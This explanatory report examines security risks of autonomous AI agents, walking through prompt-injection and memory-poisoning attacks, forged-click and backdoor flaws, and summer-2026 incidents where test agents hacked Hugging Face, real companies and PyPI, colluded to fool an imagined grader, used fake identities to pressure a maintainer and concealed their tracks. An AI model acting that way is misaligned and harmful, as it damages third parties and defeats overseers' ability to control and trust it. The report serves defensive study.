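# Security risks of autonomous AI agents on the internet, and who should be responsible for reducing them

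## How AI agents act on the internet and who handles each step

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, an agent can open a railway's website, pick a seat and pay for it, while a chatbot can tell someone which trains run on Friday. Agents now use the same shops, mailboxes, code repositories and social networks as everyone else. When an agent goes wrong or an attacker takes control of it, the damage can reach people who never chose to use one. Companies, lawyers and governments disagree about whether preventing this damage should fall to the companies that train the models, the companies that build products from them, the online services on which agents act, the firms that carry the traffic, or the state. Much of the disagreement is about who can see what an agent is doing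 and who can stop it, which depends on how agents work.

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies. To be included in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a product had to run without continuous input from its user, use tools at least three times in sequence without step-by-step instructions, make changes on a computer as well as describe them, and handle vague requests across different kinds of task. The index listed 30 products at the end of 2025, 24 of which had launched or gained major agent features in the previous two years.

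Personal agents, which run errands for one individual, became widely used only in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them, or about 2.5 million people, used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. These are Meta's own numbers, and setting up an account takes little commitment, but the daily figure is still large for a six-week-old product that spends people's money.

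OpenAI launched its rival agents, called Dots, in late September for subscribers paying $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company opened them on December 2 to $20 subscribers and, for the first time, to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Her article has no user count for Dots.

### From model to agent

A language model on its own only turns input into output. It receives text, and usually images, and returns more text. It cannot open a web page. What makes it an agent is a second program, the harness, which gives the model tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. The two work in a loop:

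1. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions, a description of each tool, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model returns a proposed action, such as opening an address or clicking a button.
3. The harness checks the action against its rules and, if they allow it, carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result (the text of a page, a screenshot, an error message) to the record and sends everything back to the model.

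The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness stops it. A long task can take many rounds.

In 2026, a US appeals court described a loop of this kind in a case about Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions on how to navigate the site. Comet's loop therefore runs between the user's computer and the company's. Each Dot, by contrast, has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), and so does each Muse. Comet usually reaches a website through an ordinary home connection, whereas agents on cloud computers connect from a data centre.

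In all these designs, the model never accesses the internet directly. Every action passes through the harness, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement. The fourth step is the weak spot, because the contents of a web page enter the same stream of input as the user's request, and the model has to distinguish instructions from other text. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model mistakes it for an instruction.

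### The parties around the loop

The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. For a personal agent, that is the user. The model developer trains the model. The deployer builds the model into a product, or puts an agent to work, and normally controls the harness. Meta plays both roles for Muse, and OpenAI plays both for Dots, but the roles often fall to different companies. Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 agents from many different sellers, and nearly all of them relied on just three families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini). A deployer can also choose an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, in which case the developer sees nothing of what the agent does.

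Platform operators run the services that agents act on, such as shops, mailboxes and payment networks. Network infrastructure providers, which carry, host or direct internet traffic for others, connect agents to these services.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the security of agents as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, makers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as merchants, and users. Its list leaves out network firms and public authorities, though there are serious arguments for adding both.

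### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman's dishwasher has stopped draining, and she tells her personal agent to find the right replacement pump and order it for no more than $80. The details below mostly follow Muse, because Meta and its partners have published a fair amount about how it works.

She has already given the agent the logins, payment rights and permissions it needs to act for her, together known as delegated authority. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much it may do in each. If she lets it read her email but not send any, an attempt to send a message should fail whatever the model outputs, because the limit is enforced outside the model.

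**The request.** At this point, only the user, the deployer and the model developer know about the planned purchase. The developer can train its model to refuse some requests, and the deployer can block them in the harness, but neither has a reason to stop a request to buy a pump.

**Reading email.** The agent needs the dishwasher's model number, so it searches her mailbox for the old receipt. The mailbox provider can see that an app with her permission is opening messages, and can cut that app off, but it can't see why the app is opening them. This is also the first step where the agent can read text from strangers, since anyone who knows her address can email her. On the help page for an earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI advises users to enable only the apps that the current task needs and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything." That is sound advice, but people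 want a personal agent mainly so that they don't have to think about such things.

**Browsing.** The agent opens search results, a repair forum and several parts shops. The networks along the way can see which sites its machine contacts, but encryption hides the pages. A content delivery network is a firm that answers requests on behalf of many websites and filters out hostile traffic. To do this it normally decrypts each request, so it can see which page the agent wants and refuse to serve it. Only the deployer sees both the traffic and the dishwasher errand behind it. Meta runs a separate program, Sentinel, on the same machine as Muse, and Sentinel must approve everything Muse does before it reaches the internet.

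The user could follow all this in the agent's activity log, but probably won't. Meta's designers let Muse do ordinary browsing without asking her. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports the designers' explanation that people who have to approve every step learn to approve everything. So Muse stops only before actions that are hard to undo.

**Logging in.** The agent picks a shop where the user has an account. When OpenAI's ChatGPT agent reaches a login page, it pauses and asks the user to take over the browser. Muse can instead use passwords from secure storage without exposing them to the model. This protects the password but does much less to protect the account, because the agent can still do whatever the account allows, within the limits that the harness enforces. The shop can demand a code from the user's phone, or lock the account if something looks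 odd, but once the login succeeds, the agent looks to the shop like a known customer.

**Paying.** Muse shows her the total and waits for her approval. Payment can then go through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. According to Stripe, more than a million businesses accept Link directly, and for the rest it issues a single-use card number that works only for the approved purchase. The agent never handles her real card details, so a thief who took control of the agent could not steal them.

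Stripe also receives information that the shop may not have. Its guide for programmers, *Enable agents to spend*, requires each request for money to include the amount and a description of the purpose, and for single-use cards, the merchant's name and web address. A payment firm can therefore know that the buyer is an agent and what the purchase is supposed to be for, and it can decline the payment. But the description comes from the agent's side, so it will be wrong if an attacker has misled the agent. Her own approval has a similar weakness, because a total of $74 looks the same whether the shop is honest or a fake with copied photographs.

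After the payment, a confirmation arrives in her mailbox, the harness passes it to the model, and the agent tells her that the pump is on its way. Only the deployer can follow the whole errand, unless she reads the log. But the deployer doesn't know what the shop knows about its other customers, or what the payment firm knows about a merchant's record of fraud.

### Why a website often cannot tell an agent from its user

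The shop in this example had little way to tell the agent from the customer, because the agent used a normal web browser, her own login and the same form she would have filled in. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. Amazon has alleged that Perplexity deliberately disguised Comet as a human user to get around Amazon's technical barriers, according to the law firm Jones Day's account of the dispute, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

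A shop that detects automated traffic still has to work out what kind it is. PPC Land puts the automated share of web requests in July 2026 at 53%, which includes search engines, price scrapers and fraudsters as well as agents acting for real customers. In a LinkedIn comment quoted by PPC Land, Brent Peterson, who writes about online commerce, said that an agent typing card details into a form looks to merchants like "the spam bots they have been fighting for years." A shop that blocks all automated traffic turns away paying customers, but letting all of it in, including the fraudsters, is worse.

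The obvious solution is for agents to stop imitating people. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that it can check out in three ways. In one, it types into a web page like a person. In the other two, it exchanges structured data with Shopify or Stripe systems built for this purpose. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move in this direction, and that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for it. According to PPC Land, a scan of more than three million websites in May 2026 found only 26 with the files required by a rival standard, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. Until such systems spread, most sites will lack agent identity, meaning verifiable information on which agent is acting, who runs it and for whom.

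### Where public authorities stand

Public authorities, which here means legislatures, regulators, courts, standards agencies and law enforcement bodies, do not handle any step of the purchase. They act before the loop starts, by setting rules for the companies in it, or after something has gone wrong. They can also order a company to change what its agents do, as in the Comet dispute. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site.

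An appeals court threw out the order on August 4. The judges reasoned that when a user sends the agent to Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They called the agent "a tool, not a person" (Ravia and Hammer, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerns only the meaning of "access" in two statutes, at an early stage of one case, and does not settle who must pay when an agent causes a loss.

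### Four ways to go wrong

The failures that agents cause are easiest to tell apart by who wanted the harm. In hijacking, an outsider who wants to do harm takes control of an agent that works for someone else, perhaps by hiding text on the repair forum that makes the agent send the pump to a different address. In overreach, the agent does harm beyond what its principal wanted, with no attacker involved. It might cancel the woman's other orders to keep her spending down. Misuse is a principal's deliberate use of an agent to do harm, such as running stolen card numbers through the shop's checkout to see which ones still work. Aggregate harm comes from the combined effect of many agents, and nobody need have wanted it. If a popular dishwasher has a faulty pump, ten thousand owners may send their agents to the same small parts shop on the same morning, and the shop's website may go down even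 though every agent did exactly what its owner asked.

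## Agents hijacked by instructions hidden in what they read

Anyone can post on the repair forum in the dishwasher example. When the agent opens a page there, the harness passes the whole page to the model, including any words too small or too pale for a person to notice. If some of those words look like an instruction, the model may carry it out. An attacker does not have to break into the user's computer, the forum or the deployer's servers.

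### Why a model follows a stranger's orders

A model receives web pages in the same stream of text as instructions from the deployer and the user. Labels show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the deployer and the user more weight than a web page. But the labels are also text, and the training usually works but sometimes fails. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes prompt injection as an attack on systems that lack a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

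Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and poorly written programs passed them to the database as part of a legitimate query. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel.

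Telling the model to ignore all instructions in outside content doesn't work well either, because the agent's task often requires following some of them. The dishwasher's owner would want her agent to follow a forum post's instructions for finding the pump's part number. An email from her sister asking to have the pump sent to a different address might be genuine. Whether the agent should obey depends on who wrote the text and what the user would want, and attackers can forge the evidence for both. The security firm Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes a July paper in which researchers disguised instructions as trusted metadata, the labels and context that an agent uses to judge everything else. This worked on coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

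Hidden instructions may be invisible to people who look at the same page. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe how their team at IBM attacked an assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone could file a bug report there. The testers put instructions inside a link with no visible text, so the report looked harmless on screen, but the assistant read the raw version, which included them. Once a project's owner had tagged the report for the assistant's attention, the testers could run their own commands on the server that hosted the assistant, and from there they reached stored copies of other projects. The assistant's developers had reasoned that an owner who tags a report consents to whatever the assistant then does, but the owner in this case could not have known what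 she was consenting to.

### Direct injection, jailbreaks and ordinary bugs

The attack on the GitHub assistant was an indirect injection, the kind that matters for hijacking. The hostile text came from a third party, and the person who set the agent to work had done nothing wrong. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text, for example to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's refund rules.

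A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. An injected instruction can instead involve a task that a personal agent is meant to do, such as forwarding an email, so a model that refuses every dangerous question may still send a stranger the contents of an inbox. The two can overlap. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* covers an attack in which an attacker uses a web page to persuade somebody else's agent that it is playing a game where the normal rules don't apply, which is a typical jailbreaking trick.

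Agents also have ordinary software bugs, whose effects can look much the same to the victim. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic, lets the company's Claude model operate web pages. It has nine built-in tasks, including one that reads the user's Gmail, and starts a task when the user clicks a certain button. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security showed that the extension never checked whether a person had made the click. Any other extension that could run a script on Claude's website could forge the click with six lines of code. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but anyone who had turned on "Act without asking" would have seen no request. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version and found the flaw still there on July 14, almost eight weeks after Manifold reported it.

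Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, but that stretches the term. The attacker supplied no text, because the prompt came from Anthropic's own list, and the attack worked whichever Claude model the user had chosen. Manifold says one added line of code would reject forged clicks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* makes a similar point about Anthropic's earlier fix, which limited what other programs could request but not which programs could make requests. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that another researcher used a single rogue extension in September to take over the agents in five browsers, and that Google and Microsoft issued patches. A vendor can patch a missing check, but no single line of code can fix prompt injection, because it exploits the way the model reads.

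### The confused deputy

Computer scientists have long called this kind of problem the confused deputy. An outsider tricks a program into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The user doesn't have to break into anything, because the compiler is allowed to write to the file and has no way to check whose purpose the write serves.

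An agent can do an unusual amount on its user's behalf. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that a browser agent has no credentials of its own and works inside accounts where the user has already logged in, so an attacker does not need to steal a password. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers demonstrated a set of attacks called PleaseFix on five AI browsers. Zahn (2026), in *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, reports that one email was enough to hijack each of them. With Claude in Chrome, the victim only had to ask for a summary of the inbox. The attackers could then copy the victim's Gmail, share the victim's Google Drive, and take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude. Zahn adds that Claude's mode for asking permission before acting did not stop them.

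*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives outside text the trust that belongs to its principal. Chu classified the papers alone, with nobody to cross-check, so this cause may not explain every attack, but it fits the cases above.

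The traditional fix for a confused deputy is to pass the permission along with the request. The compiler's user would give it the right to write to one particular file, and the compiler would use only that right. This is harder with an agent because people want it to work out which permissions a task needs. If users had to list the mailbox search, the forum and the shop in advance, they would be doing much of the task themselves.

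### Poisoned memory

An ordinary injection stops affecting an agent when the task ends. But many agents keep notes between tasks to remember a user's preferences, and an attacker who gets a false note into that memory can influence the agent for much longer. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint found that a web page or document can plant a fake vendor in an agent's memory, which the agent then presents as real months later. The dishwasher owner's agent might read such a page in March and recommend a fraudulent parts shop in September, even if none of the pages it opened that day were suspicious.

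Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured how hard it is to plant a note like this. They ran their own mail server, put one hostile email among harmless ones, and had an agent check the inbox. The attack counted as a full success only if the agent stored the false memory, did not hint at it in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback. To write that email, the researchers trained a small language model against an imitation agent. They rewarded the model when the imitation agent stored the false memory and did not reveal it in its reply.

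Across 56 test cases not used in the training, the attack fully succeeded 87.5% of the time against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against one running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These agents checked the mail on a schedule, in the background. The rates fell to 75% and 48.2% when a user had asked for a summary and was there to read the reply.

These numbers are probably higher than an attacker would get in practice. The experiment started with the email already in the inbox, so spam filters couldn't catch it, and neither model is its developer's newest. The researchers also tested an obvious countermeasure, having the user ask the agent to report everything it had checked and done. Full success on GPT-5.4 dropped to 1.8%, because the agent nearly always revealed the attack. But it still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report,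 understand it and delete the memory.

One weaker model, MiniMax-M2.5, often exposed the attack by accident because it tended to include its reasoning in its replies. Developers aim for agents that leave such reasoning out, which makes attacks harder to notice.

### Compromised tools and models

The Frontier Model Forum notes that an attacker who controls one of an agent's tools can use it to run hostile code and to inject prompts through the results it returns. Sometimes the agent installs the malicious tool itself. Adversa AI describes how researchers hid text one pixel high on a web page, which made Amazon's coding agent Kiro rewrite its own list of tools and start one that the attacker controlled. The attack also depended on Kiro being able to edit that list. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

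Careless default permissions can also let one injection compromise many agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises work by the security firm Zenity on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for companies that run their own agents. The researchers got one publicly accessible agent to reveal its temporary cloud credentials. By default, these gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same customer's account and region, including their private conversations and long-term memories.

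Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four separate teams that broke agents within about ten days in July 2026. One forged the click in Claude for Chrome, and another poisoned an agent's memory. The third demonstration dealt with connectors, which link agents to outside services. A user approves a connector once, and that approval also covers any later changes to it. In the fourth, the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open-weight model. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* reports that this took ten training examples and less than $100, and that the backdoor let an attacker run code remotely.

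In all four cases, the agent or the program around it trusted something without checking where it came from. This is a looser connection than the single flaw Constantin argues they share. Adversa AI, writing about the same ten days, says that attackers always got in through content the agent read and never through code they ran. That is wrong for the forged click, which needs a hostile extension running in the browser. It doesn't fit the poisoned model well either, because the damage is in the model's parameters before the agent reads anything, and a filter that inspects web pages and emails would not find it.

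### Three conditions for stealing data

In *The Summer of Johann*, the programmer Simon Willison uses a test he calls the "lethal trifecta" to judge whether injection can leak private information. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content where an attacker can hide instructions, and can send data out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the leak.

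An email agent normally meets all three conditions because the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send mail. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

Taking away an agent's right to send mail may not be enough, because it can leak data in many other ways. Willison lists several, including images that load from an attacker's server and any tool that can make a web request. Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites can also fail if one of them is a cloud host where the attacker can rent space. Adversa AI's digest describes how a researcher got Claude to leak facts from its memory by following links arranged by letter of the alphabet, spelling out the facts one link at a time. Claude only read web pages, but whoever ran the server could see which ones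 it requested.

The pump purchase meets the conditions too. The agent can read the woman's mailbox and knows her address, it opens a forum and several shops that it has no reason to trust, and it could send data out through any page request or order form. The main danger here, though, is a hijacked purchase. Untrusted content and the power to spend money are enough for a hijacker to have the pump sent elsewhere or the order placed with a fake shop, without any of her secrets. Willison's test covers only leaks, so an agent that passes it can still lose its user $74.

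The test implies that no agent should meet all three conditions at once. For email, the Forum suggests letting the agent read only trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each option removes something people want. An agent that ignores unknown senders will miss the parts shop's delivery notice, and one that writes only to approved addresses can't answer a new customer. For the purchase, the woman could find the model number herself, give it to an agent with no access to her mailbox, and pay without the agent's help. That would be much safer, but the agent would do little more for her than a search engine already can.

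A less drastic version applies the rule to each step. One agent reads the mailbox and passes on only the model number, and a second agent, which never sees the mailbox, does the browsing. The harness has to check that the message between them is a model number, since free text could carry the injection. This works for a pump but would be far less useful for planning a family holiday, where the second agent needs many details about the family.

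Browser agents that work inside a user's logged-in accounts break the rule by design. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) recalled predicting two days earlier that the whole idea of a browser-agent extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. Anthropic had just announced its own extension as an invitation-only trial, with long warnings about prompt injection. By July 2026, every paying Claude subscriber could use it.

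### How often attacks succeed

In 2025, Gray Swan AI organised a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, hosted the contest, which covered 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios. The Decoder reports that 12.7% of attacks succeeded on average, and that every agent failed at least once in every category of attack. The categories included getting prohibited information out of a model, so the 12.7% figure covers some plain jailbreaks as well as hijacking.

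The contest also showed that repeating an attack makes it much more likely to succeed. On a selected set of attacks, a single try succeeded in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and nearly every attack worked within ten tries. This is about what would be expected if the attempts were independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten attempts, this is 89% when p = 20% and over 99.9% when p = 60%.

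Much smaller success rates also add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers this probability to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. An agent that ignores an email once will probably ignore an identical copy, so the attacker has to keep changing the text. This was easy in the test by Eykholt and colleagues, because the GitHub assistant posted detailed comments even when an attack failed, and an attacker could practise on their own project before moving to a more valuable one.

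Whether agents fail independently matters less to someone who attacks many people at once. If a fraudster sends one email to a million agents and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of hijacked agents is 1,000, however closely their failures are linked. Linked failures make the results more extreme, so that many attacks hijack no agents and an occasional one hijacks a very large number. This is a realistic worry because most agents run on a few families of models.

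Some recent results look better for the defenders. Willison (2026) discusses a public prompt-injection challenge in which all 6,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had had a one-in-2,000 chance of success, there would have been only about a 5% chance of them all failing, so the true rate for attempts of that kind was probably lower still. But Willison warns that the result guarantees nothing against a more sophisticated attacker, and the memory experiment supports this warning. Before using their trained attacker, Zhang and colleagues tried five well-known handwritten attacks on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. All five had a success rate of zero on both models, so testing only these attacks would have wrongly suggested that the agents were safe.

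### What has happened outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence of real attacks than evidence that attacks are possible. Zhang and colleagues used invented users on isolated machines, and the IBM team worked on a copy of the assistant that no customer was using. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* states that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation, and PointGuard sells security products, so it has no motive to understate the danger. Chu writes that attackers are exploiting agents' tools and connections, and gives two examples. One is an espionage campaign in which the spies were the agent's own principals, so it was misuse rather than hijacking. The other is a vulnerability in a browser extension, which shows that an attack was possible but not that anyone was attacked.

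There are two plausible reasons for the gap. One is that until the autumn of 2026, few people had an agent that could spend their money, so criminals had little to gain. That protection is disappearing as Muse and its rivals spread. The other is that victims may not notice. After a well-made attack on an email agent, the user sees only a normal summary of the inbox. If money goes missing months later because of a false note in the agent's memory, she has little reason to connect the loss to the attack.

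## Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task and do harm when nobody has attacked it. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior". The term fits an assistant that fulfills a request in a way the user would hate.

Overreach has at least three sources, any of which could spoil the purchase of the dishwasher pump. The agent may misread an instruction. If told to spend no more than $80, it might apply that limit to all the woman's shopping that week and cancel her other orders. It may also act on a false assumption about its situation, such as mistaking a slow confirmation page for a failed payment and ordering a second pump. Or it may interpret the request and the situation correctly but pursue the goal by means its principal would forbid, such as inventing a repair business to get a trade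 discount.

A clearer request would prevent the misreading, and better information would correct the false belief. Neither helps much with an agent that knows its principal would object and goes ahead anyway. Preventing that requires different training or a limit the agent can't get around.

The best-documented cases date from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents in their tests had attacked real organisations. All the tests measured hacking ability, so the agents were supposed to attack something, but not these organisations. The testers had reduced the safeguards that come with released products to see everything the models could do. OpenAI's tests were meant to be isolated from the internet, but the isolation failed. The other tests were not isolated.

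### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent's instructions specified which flaw to use and included a warning that any other approach would fail.

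Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of them. The agents were meant to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and transcripts. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

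Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test would accept. They held back because they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the test. Instead, they carried out the attack to try to fool the grader they had imagined, and many hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face.

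OpenAI reported that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60% mainly sought information on the grader, while about 30% mainly sought solutions or other agents' records.

The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and one agent noted that the attack was outside the task's scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents did occasionally reject a plan on ethical grounds. One vetoed emailing a researcher for access to data because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), even though the group had already broken into the computer it would have used to send the email. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a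 human, but none did.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 units of Hugging Face's data-processing system, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used credentials exposed online to get into four accounts on other services, according to an update from OpenAI (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, cut off the agents' access on July 13, and announced the incident on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's systems started the investigation that revealed the connection. OpenAI told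 Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in its research network. On-call staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service, investigators found that agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the route they had used and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet the next day. Hugging Face could have fixed the flaws the agents exploited, but it didn't know a test was under way, and only OpenAI could call it off.

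The outside researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They warn that the model may have described the agents too charitably. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than Hugging Face's account of the break-in, which it reconstructed from more than 17,000 recorded events.

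### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents across six runs, affecting three organisations. In each test, the agent had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

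Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found a real one whose website had the same name, and broke into it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company's systems were real, but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly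 because the computers gave the year as 2026.

In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the system was real and unrelated to the test.

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some activity had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It identified the three incidents on July 24, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, and published its findings on July 30, while still trying to reach the third organisation. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the review had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

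Anthropic or Irregular could have prevented the three incidents by checking the connection before the tests began, and could have stopped them sooner by monitoring the runs as they happened. The victims could have made the break-ins harder, since the agents got in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. PyPI's security system limited the damage by automatically removing the harmful package, though only after other people's computers had run it.

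### A government tester has the same problem

AISI tests new AI models for the British government. In late July 2026, it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

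By these figures, about 21% of Mythos 5's runs went wrong (nine out of 43), compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's (one out of 35). The runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent.

In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

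AISI was the first to notice the behaviour. On July 28, three days after it began, AISI's security team got an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI also told GitHub, which helped notify the users involved. AISI published its report on August 4.

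AISI was also the party best placed to prevent the incident. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but it hadn't told them what they must not do online. Its security team was watching for unusual traffic in general, but nobody had built a monitor to follow the test itself and block actions outside its scope. AISI admits it had accepted these risks with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

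### Faulty tests or faulty models

In its July report, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. Anthropic had told the models to break into a company and had wrongly told them they were offline. It argued that the models had therefore, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

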